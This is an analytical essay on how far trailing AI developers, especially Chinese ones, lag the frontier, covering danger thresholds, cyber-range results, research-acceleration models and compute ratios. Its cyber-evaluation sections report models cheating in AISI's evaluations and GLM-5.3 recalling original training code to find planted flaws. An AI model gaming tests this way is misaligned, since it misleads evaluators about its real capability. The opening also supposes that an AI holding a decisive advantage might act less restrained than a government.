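The extreme case of relative value is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom compares the lag between the leading project and the next with the time the leader's AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rivals in past technology races were usually months or years apart, so if this transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably complete it before any follower begins. If it takes decades, followers will have time to copy the leader's methods, poach its staff and catch up. For lengths in between, the result could go either way. How much a five-month lag matters therefore depends on how much the leader can do in five months.

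An actor with such an advantage may not use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not force the Soviet Union to give up its own programme. Bostrom thought an AI in a similar position might be less restrained than a government, since it might not share humans' aversion to risk or need to hold a coalition together.

The Modern War Institute article gives reasons to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than being first. But the article allows for a "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Ding's argument applies less to such a weapon, because a leading state could use it before its factories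 and offices had adapted.

The answer also affects absolute thresholds. A follower nine months from a dangerous capability may never reach it if the leader gains the power to stop that follower within the next six months.

### How developers define danger levels

OpenAI and Anthropic each define capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High for models that could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones. For biological and chemical weapons, High means giving real help to novices who want to make known weapons, and Critical includes helping experts develop new ones. Anthropic divides its two levels for these weapons similarly. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help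 to expert teams in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

OpenAI set these levels against baselines from fixed years. For biology, it compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. If it compared each new model with the previous one instead, a series of small improvements might never cross the threshold. For AI research, OpenAI measures the speed-up against its researchers' output in 2024. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, so the precautions required at a fixed capability level could still depend on what rivals do.

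The cyber levels are less stable. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical. The outlet describes that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance. A system considered hardened today may not be in 2028, so the threshold will move as defences improve, even if its wording stays the same.

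None of these definitions contains a quantity like 25 kg of U-235. To decide whether a model gives "significant" help, someone has to choose the tasks, the people and the size of effect that counts. Outside tests inform that decision but don't settle it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Those results could support either a High or a Critical rating. According to a secondhand account in gentic.news, Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, not on a metric, when it decided that its Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

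Test results also depend on how evaluators run the tests. AISI found that raising the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the frontier seems to move. An evaluator who doubles the computing budget may therefore get a different result, whereas a nuclear inspector who measures a sample again can expect the same one. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

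Nuclear thresholds have also been easier to observe from outside. In 1949 American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the Soviet test. According to the Modern War Institute article, the first superintelligent AI probably wouldn't leave any such trace, and people would likely recognise it only gradually.

### One exercise from April to July 2026

A set exercise avoids many of these problems because it defines success in advance and stays the same for every model. The best-documented example is "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and finishes when it has taken over the whole network. AISI allows each attempt 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

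In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 followed within the month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

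| Result published | Model | Weights | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 3 of 10 |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in AISI's May figures) |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open, Chinese | 1 of 10 |

Four closed models had finished the exercise before K3, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest, ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. K3 was the first Chinese model and the first open-weight model known to have finished the exercise.

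The announcements of Mythos Preview and K3 were 100 days apart, a lag of 3.3 months, which is shorter than K3's general lag of four to five months. The figure is also uncertain, because the date of a first success depends a lot on luck. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, and three in ten with a rate from 7% to 65%.

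K3 is further behind on average progress. It reached step 17 on average, one step beyond Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about five months earlier, but well short of Mythos Preview's 22. The best American models had by then reached 28.5. If the threshold were six completed attempts in ten, the American models would have crossed it in May, but K3 would not have done so in July.

How much reliability matters depends on the use. If an attacker can retry freely, a model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Retrying is easy in the exercise, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network a failed attempt could warn the victim. CAISI therefore takes K3's success as evidence only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

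### When a Chinese model reaches Mythos's level

Forecasts made in mid-2026 put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos well within a year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.ai's Tang Jie told Elon Musk in June that China would have one before the end of the year. The date matches his forecast about Fable. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of AISI said around the same time that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Counted from Mythos Preview's launch, that range runs from early September to early November. scaling01's national trend line, which measures general capability, gave March 2027.

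"Mythos's level" means different things in these forecasts, so they don't all estimate the same date. K3 had already finished the network exercise in July. On 14 August Z.ai said that its new GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was far behind on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0%. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* notes that nobody had independently verified the figures.

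Later tests by others gave mixed results. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Anthropic has little reason to flatter a competitor, but it does have reason to stress the danger of open weights. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different assessment.

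Irregular also found that, in tests with flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 often recalled the original code from its training, which it could compare with the altered version to find the flaw. Reconstructed code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This method doesn't work on unfamiliar software, which is a reason to distrust high scores for finding flaws. Closed models do the same thing, so the problem affects their scores too.

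If finishing the exercise once is enough, a Chinese model had reached Mythos Preview's level by July. In Anthropic's attack tests, a Chinese model was close by September, and on scaling01's trend, one would not reach that level in general capability until March. These dates span eight months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of threshold rather than from uncertainty about how fast Chinese developers work. Comparisons of earlier models also depend on what is measured. CAISI (2026) matched GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities with those of Opus 4.6, as AISI did, but matched its general capabilities with those of GPT-5.2, which is two months older than Opus 4.6.

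### Whether the world adapts first

A fixed capability may matter less by the time a follower reaches it, and there is some reason to expect this in cyber. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks was one of the main reasons Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing, a restricted programme, instead of releasing it generally. Defenders in the programme could look for flaws before attackers had an equal tool. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise describes the lag of open models as preparation time. If defenders use that time well, the easiest targets will be gone before a Chinese model equals Mythos Preview.

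Early experience gives the argument some support. Epoch AI points out that the release of GPT-5.5, which is nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. But OpenAI can monitor and ban GPT-5.5's users, which no developer can do once it has published a model's weights. Defenders benefit from open models too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find holes in live networks. The experts he cites expect more attacks in the near term and a better balance later.

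Adaptation changes how much damage the follower's model could do when it arrives, but not the date it arrives, so the two should be estimated separately. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every six months. After K3's 3.3-month lag, 68% would still be exposed, compared with 45% after seven months and 28% after eleven. A longer lag improves safety only if defenders actually make the repairs.

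Defences will not improve evenly. In a fictional ChinaTalk scenario, a Chinese developer releases a Mythos-level model to everyone, and the attacks fall hardest on Chinese companies because America and its allies have already used Mythos to strengthen their systems. Small firms and hospitals with old equipment are in a similar position in any country. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the centre commonly sees. He advises patching flaws within hours, not days. For a company that has changed nothing since April, Mythos Preview's abilities are as dangerous in a follower's hands as they were in Anthropic's.

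The leading developer keeps showing what trailing developers will be able to do next. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with endpoint protection, encrypted internal traffic and no planted route for the attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

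The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No human defenders responded, AISI had switched off some of Windows' own protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Astra was released only five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, whose success AISI had taken as evidence about weakly defended networks. Haigh applies the usual lag of four to six months and expects open models to have cyber skills like Astra's during 2027. Defenders who spend this year preparing for Mythos Preview's level will then have to prepare for Astra's. Reaching a fixed level also takes less computing power each year, so more trailing developers will reach it over time.

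Defenders have much less room to adapt to biological threats. A company can install a software patch overnight, but in 2020 the first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months to go from a published genetic sequence to emergency approval, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Most of the lags measured so far between leading and trailing AI developers are shorter than eleven months. If a leading model could help someone design a new pathogen, trailing developers' models could probably do the same before anyone had a vaccine for it.

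## What happens when AI speeds up the leader's research

AI models help developers build the next models, whereas enriched uranium cannot help a state build more centrifuges. The leader may therefore speed up as its models improve. A follower that stays six months behind would then fall further behind in capability, because the leader would make more progress in each six months than in the previous six.

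### What six months is worth

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The capability gap for a follower that stayed six months behind throughout would therefore have nearly doubled, from about 4 points to about 7.5.

Conversely, if a follower had stayed exactly 4 points behind the leader, its lag would have fallen from six months to just over three.

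Something like this seems to have happened with Chinese models. When one first passed GPT-4's level in May 2024, the lag was 14 months. Globaia, which charts AI trends using Epoch's data, gives GPT-4 a score of 122. The best model in May 2024 scored no higher than 130, the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released a month later, so the gap was at most about 8 points. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points and about six months. The two comparisons cover slightly different groups of models, but they suggest that the lag in months more than halved while the gap in points did not shrink.

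The acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and doesn't look like the result of a feedback loop. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the data since 2023, and on three of four measures the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A new method of this kind raises the leader's pace once, so a developer that stays the same number of months behind faces a larger capability gap, which then stops growing. If AI itself drives the research, the leader's pace keeps rising and the gap keeps growing.

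### A model of the leader's path

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader whose research speeds up in this way. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the model describes the period from the automation of AI engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. With L for the leader's capability, its progress at any moment is:

dL/dt = φ(L) · (x · K)^ε

- L runs from 0, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every field. The left side, dL/dt, is how much of that distance the leader covers per month.
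- K is the leader's installed computing power, which doubles every six months.
- x is the share of that compute that goes to capability research. At full speed it is 50%, with 5% for safety research and the rest for customers.
- ε determines how much extra research compute raises the pace. Gan sets it at 1/2, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Compute that doubles every six months therefore doubles the pace every twelve.
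- φ(L) is research productivity, or how much progress the leader gets from a given amount of compute when its best model is at level L. Gan makes it proportional to 10^L, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start.

The term φ(L) creates the feedback, since progress raises L and a higher L speeds up progress. Gan chooses the remaining constant so that the whole path takes 18 months, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With these values the equation has an exact solution, where t is the number of months since the start:

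10^(−L) = 1 − 0.4922 · (2^(t/12) − 1)

At 18 months the right side equals 0.1, so L equals 1. The leader passes the halfway point at about month 15 and covers the last quarter of the scale in the final month. By the end it is moving 28 times as fast as at the start. Better models account for a factor of 10 and extra compute for a factor of 2.8.

| Month | Leader's level | Leader's pace per month | Gap if the lag stays at six months | Lag if the gap stays at 0.06 |
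|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 6 months |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 3.1 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 1.3 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.71 | under 6 days |

A follower six months behind the leader trails by 0.06 of the scale at the start and by 0.71 at the end. When the leader surpasses human scientists in every field, this follower is less than a third of the way there.

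The lag may not stay at six months. It will do so only if the follower repeats the leader's whole acceleration half a year later, and a follower that keeps its old pace will fall further behind. Gan models the follower with a separate equation, in which knowledge from the leader supplies most of the follower's early progress.

Gan presents the inputs as illustrative assumptions. The gap widens in every case considered here, but some inputs greatly affect how much. If better models didn't speed up research at all and the path still took 18 months, growth in compute alone would widen the gap from 0.16 to 0.45. If the path took 36 months, with the other assumptions unchanged, the gap would grow from 0.02 to 0.60.

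Whether the gap appears to widen also depends on the scale. Nobody has shown that a step of 0.1 represents the same gain in ability near the top of the scale as near the bottom, and if an index counted each month of the leader's progress as one unit, the gap would not widen. The date when each developer reaches a specific ability does not depend on the scale.

### Whether automated research entrenches a lead

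The argument that speeding up research with AI widens the lead follows from φ(L). The leader gets the best model first, and that model makes its research more productive than anyone else's. The leader then gets the next model sooner, so its advantage grows. On Gan's numbers, a six-month lead makes the leader's research about 14% more productive than the follower's at the start of the path and five times as productive at the end, for the same compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar argument that self-improving AI could secure America's lead over China.

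Parker Whitfill, who has since studied Anthropic's progress for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has questioned whether the conclusion follows. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would now be ahead of OpenAI and would have spent far less, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

Whitfill is right that a better research tool helps anyone who can use it, but his example leaves out the follower's need to catch up first. A follower that uses GPT-8 as a customer does not have GPT-8's weights, training data or training code, so it must still build its own model at roughly that level before it can build a better one. OpenAI can use GPT-8 to develop GPT-9 as soon as GPT-8 finishes training.

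In Gan's equation, a follower that does all its research with the leader's latest model has the leader's research productivity. If it also has as much research compute, the two advance at the same speed. The gap stays at 0.06, but the lag shrinks from six months to under six days. The follower almost catches up, but to take the lead it still needs more compute or better methods, or the leader has to stop.

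With a quarter of the leader's research compute, the same follower progresses half as fast. By month 18 the gap has grown to 0.56, but the lag has fallen to 3.6 months. Someone who watched only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

The leader can also refuse access to its models. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping competitors. The simplest way is not to sell GPT-8. A leader can keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker or narrower one, or limit how much work outsiders may run. Even a short delay becomes valuable when progress is fast. If customers get each model two months after the leader's own researchers do, the leader's researchers are about 5% more productive than a customer's at the start of Gan's path and two and a half times as productive at the end. However, the delay reduces the revenue the leader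 uses to buy chips.

Anthropic already withholds some of its best models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models were behind the gains METR found at Anthropic, and that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company also withheld the causes of its speed-up, partly because publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap".

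A follower with full access to the leader's models would still need a great deal of computing power to use them. Globaia reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A follower that stole the weights would have to find enough chips to run a comparable number of agents.

The dispute therefore depends mainly on how the leader's released models compare with those it keeps to itself, and on how much compute the follower has. As long as leaders sell models close to their best, Whitfill's argument is a reason to expect that a well-equipped follower can fall only so far behind. It is a much weaker reason to expect that follower to overtake the leader.

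### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. According to Globaia, the company divided the work into 378 kinds of task and rated each one monthly from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. The share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. No part of the work was fully automated.

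Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings and then compared them with ratings by its staff. The two sets of ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two employees rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude was at least as consistent as people.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If the tasks Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what it does.

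Measures of individual output give much higher figures. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Employees using the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In a May review of Anthropic's evidence, METR (2026) had criticised a similar survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

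Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company would not become 12 times as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% no faster, the overall pace would only double. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily account for much of that 45%.

A doubling is close to what METR found. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

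Part of the evidence is that the scores of Anthropic's best models, on its own version of ECI, rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

| Evidence | Figure | Who measured it |
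|---|---|---|
| Share of research work that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, using Claude |
| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Individual productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times | Employees' own estimates, collected by METR |
| Pace of benchmark progress, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's scores |
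| The same, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times | METR |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement |

Only METR's figures for pace come from outside Anthropic, and they too rest largely on data Anthropic supplied. The result also depends on how the analyst treats the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9.

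The drop to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models has two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trailed the frontier in 2025, so that part of its rapid progress was catching up. In that case 1.4 is more accurate, and the frontier that followers are chasing has accelerated less than Anthropic has. Or the other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

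Epoch's data do not show whether progress at the frontier has sped up again. The ECI frontier rose in a straight line from September 2024 until November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. A line that starts at GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year reaches about 167 by then. One model six or seven points above the trend could be the start of a steeper climb or just an unusually good release.

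Outsiders cannot properly check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Anthropic's published figures are not far below METR's. thezvi reports estimates of at least 1.5 from the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5. Globaia attributes the difference from METR's 1.9 mainly to newer models that Anthropic has not released.

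Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public report understated the acceleration. The disagreement over the number is small, but it mattered somewhat whether the public was told the figure was above or below two, because Anthropic had treated a doubling as worth reporting on.

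A doubled pace could mean either that AI raised research speed once, as the reasoning models did, or that each improvement is speeding up the next. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Globaia explains that a single jump would lead to about as much progress in 2027 as two years at the old rate, whereas the AI Futures Project's model of a feedback loop gives four to five years' worth.

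If progress had been running at 15 ECI points a year, a six-month lag would be worth 15 points after a single jump in the rate. With a feedback loop, the same lag would average 30 to 37 points over 2027, if the scale is still meaningful at such high scores. The data are consistent with either a single jump or a feedback loop.

### Lag, gap and waiting time under acceleration

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 15 ECI points a year, and the follower is 7.5 points, or six months, behind. One or both then double their pace to 30. The table shows where the follower stands a year later. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped at that point. The last column gives the time from the start until the follower reaches a fixed level, 30 points above its starting score.

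| Who doubles their pace | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time | Time to the fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5 points | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Only the leader | 22.5 points | 9 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| The leader at once, the follower six months later | 15 points | 6 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| Both at once | 7.5 points | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |

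The follower never reaches parity in any of these cases, yet its lag can rise, fall or stay where it was.

Calendar lag is also slow to show an acceleration. If only the leader speeds up, the gap has doubled to 15 points halfway through the year, but the lag is still six months. The follower has only just reached the level the leader was at when it sped up, and up to that point the lag reflects the leader's old pace.

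When the leader speeds up, the follower reaches a fixed level no later than before, and may reach it sooner. If the leader sells models that speed up research, or the follower develops such models itself, the follower also moves faster. In the last row of the table, the follower is as many points behind as before but reaches the fixed level a year earlier. For a fixed threshold such as help with biological weapons, this earlier arrival makes the last row worse than the second, where the follower ends up three times as far behind.

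Forecasts that assume a steady pace miss this effect. At month 12 of Gan's path, a follower six months behind is at 0.10 and gains 0.022 a month. At that pace it would need 41 more months to reach the top of the scale, but if it repeats the leader's path it gets there in 12 months. scaling01's forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview 7.7 months after K3's announcement also assumes a steady pace. If Chinese developers had doubled their pace on the day of the announcement, the wait would have been under four months. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether Chinese developers have sped up.

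## Compute as a predictor of catch-up

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a Chinese AI laboratory has, even though they can't see how fast its research is going. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. If so, analysts might be able to use a developer's chip count to estimate how soon it could catch up, much as they use Iran's centrifuge count to estimate its breakout time.

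### Chips and fissile material

Like weapons-grade uranium, advanced AI chips are scarce and very hard to make in secret. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, as 80,000 Hours explains. AI chips also need a very fast kind of memory that China can't make in large enough quantities. American rules have barred its sale to China since December 2024.

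Analysts can estimate production because there are so few suppliers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects American output in 2026 to equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. It expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The Hudson Institute, which cites these figures, puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of America's. The upper estimate for Huawei is more than twice the lower one, so the count is much rougher than the one the IAEA used to have in Iran.

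A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because training a model doesn't use it up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment and argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. A developer with few chips can still use most of them to train one important model. But a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would need four years to match the leader's three-month training run, and better algorithms would make most of that computation unnecessary long before it finished.

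Developers also need chips to serve their customers, so a total count overstates how many are used for research. If American companies used half their chips to serve customers and Chinese companies used only a quarter, a 16-fold American advantage in total chips would shrink to less than 11-fold in research chips. A follower in a hurry could move chips from serving customers to research, much as a state could switch a civilian enrichment plant to producing weapons material.

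The 25 kg threshold is the hardest part of the nuclear calculation to reproduce for AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China, like a state seeking a nuclear deterrent, needs only a "critical mass" of chips large enough to match the leading American training runs, rather than parity. CSIS puts those runs at about 100,000 chips, the size of a cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, but expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. If so, the critical mass will grow more than tenfold in a few years, so it can't be a fixed threshold like the 25 kg.

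### From a compute ratio to a lag

A follower with fewer chips than the leader has today may have as many as the leader had a year or two ago. It can also use today's algorithms, which get more out of each chip. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's compute, and both use equally good algorithms. The leader's training compute grows by a factor *k* each year, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by *A* each year. The leader's effective compute therefore grows by a factor *g* = *k* × *A*. The follower has 1/R of the leader's effective compute, and the leader had that amount *t* years ago, where g^t = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

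Months behind = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

This is the earlier formula for calendar lag, the gap divided by the leader's yearly gain, with both measured in logarithms of effective compute.

If the United States has a 16-fold advantage in compute, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, then g is 15 and the lag is 12 × ln 16 / ln 15, or about 12 months. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, g is 30 and the lag falls to about ten months.

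IFP's own estimate is about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk, which also reports the 16-fold ratio. IFP based this estimate on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. In the formula, 13 months corresponds to effective compute growing about 13-fold a year. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring about the method, but it is little evidence for the ratio because both calculations start from the same 16.

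Counting errors matter less here than in the nuclear case. A hidden plant with a tenth of the centrifuges takes ten times as long to enrich the same amount of uranium. In the AI formula, multiplying the ratio by ten adds about ten months to the lag, and doubling it adds about three, whatever the starting point.

The formula still predicts a longer lag than the seven months that Epoch AI has observed on average since 2023. At 15-fold growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fivefold shortfall in effective compute, while the formula assumes a 16-fold shortfall. ChinaTalk attributes the difference to distillation, which it credits with removing about half the lag, and to other ways of following American work. Part of the difference could also come from the 16-fold ratio itself.

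### Whose chips to count

Other estimates of the American advantage range from about fivefold to a hundredfold. The Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3, according to Just Security. The AI Futures Project also uses a ratio of about five. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the advantage of American laboratories at tenfold to a hundredfold, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

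| Estimate | American advantage | Lag if g is 15 | Lag if g is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in Just Security | 5.3 times | 7 months | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic against two Chinese companies | over 10 times | over 10 months | over 8 months |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | 16 times | 12 months | 10 months |
| Lin Junyang, in eWeek | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 20 months | 8 to 16 months |
| IFP on chip production, in the Hudson Institute | 43 to 111 times | 17 to 21 months | 13 to 17 months |

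The Federal Reserve's ratio would explain the whole seven-month lag even without distillation. Any estimate of how much Chinese developers rely on American models therefore depends on which ratio is used.

The ratios differ partly because they measure different things. The Federal Reserve's ratio covers all high-end compute in each country, including chips that never train a frontier model, while ChinaTalk describes the 16-fold figure as a comparison of the leading AI laboratories. 80,000 Hours applies that figure to the two countries as a whole, which conflicts with the Federal Reserve's shares. The laboratory comparison is better for predicting when the next leading model will appear, because a model depends on the compute its developer can use.

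A government could change that comparison without buying more chips, by pooling those its country already has. The AI Futures Project notes that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. Suppose five American developers each had a fifth of their country's compute, and China had a fifth as much as America in total. If Beijing pooled all of it in one project, that project would match each American developer, even though America would still have five times as much compute as China. In practice, a pooled project would probably fall short of that. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that each of America's tech giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined.

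The AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%, so comparing budgets understates the gap in compute.

Over longer periods, the growth rate of effective compute matters as much as the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, because the same shortage of chips means a longer lag when the leader's progress slows. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, projects that if exports of chipmaking tools stopped now, China could be making about a hundredth as many AI chips as America by the mid-2030s. Its founder, Saif Khan, discusses the projection in ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. A 100-fold gap in available compute would mean a lag of about 20 months if effective compute were still growing 15-fold a year, but nearly three years if it were growing only fivefold.

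### The falling price of a fixed level

The compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability falls every year, even though matching the frontier takes more. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today will take 30,000 in a year and 10,000 in two, with training runs of the same length. The nuclear equivalent would be the IAEA's 25 kg shrinking to about 8 kg after one year and under 3 kg after two.

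Nobody is sure how fast this happens. Common estimates put the gain at about threefold or sixfold a year. Another approach starts from the first model to reach a given capability and tracks how little compute later models need to match it. This approach gives gains of 16-fold to 60-fold.

Critics of the high figures point out that they depend heavily on a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers apparently used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looked remarkably efficient. Excluding those models brings the result much closer to the lower estimates. Still, if the leader reaches a dangerous capability wastefully, a follower can reach it soon afterwards with far less compute, so the high figures may be right for some capability levels and badly wrong for others.

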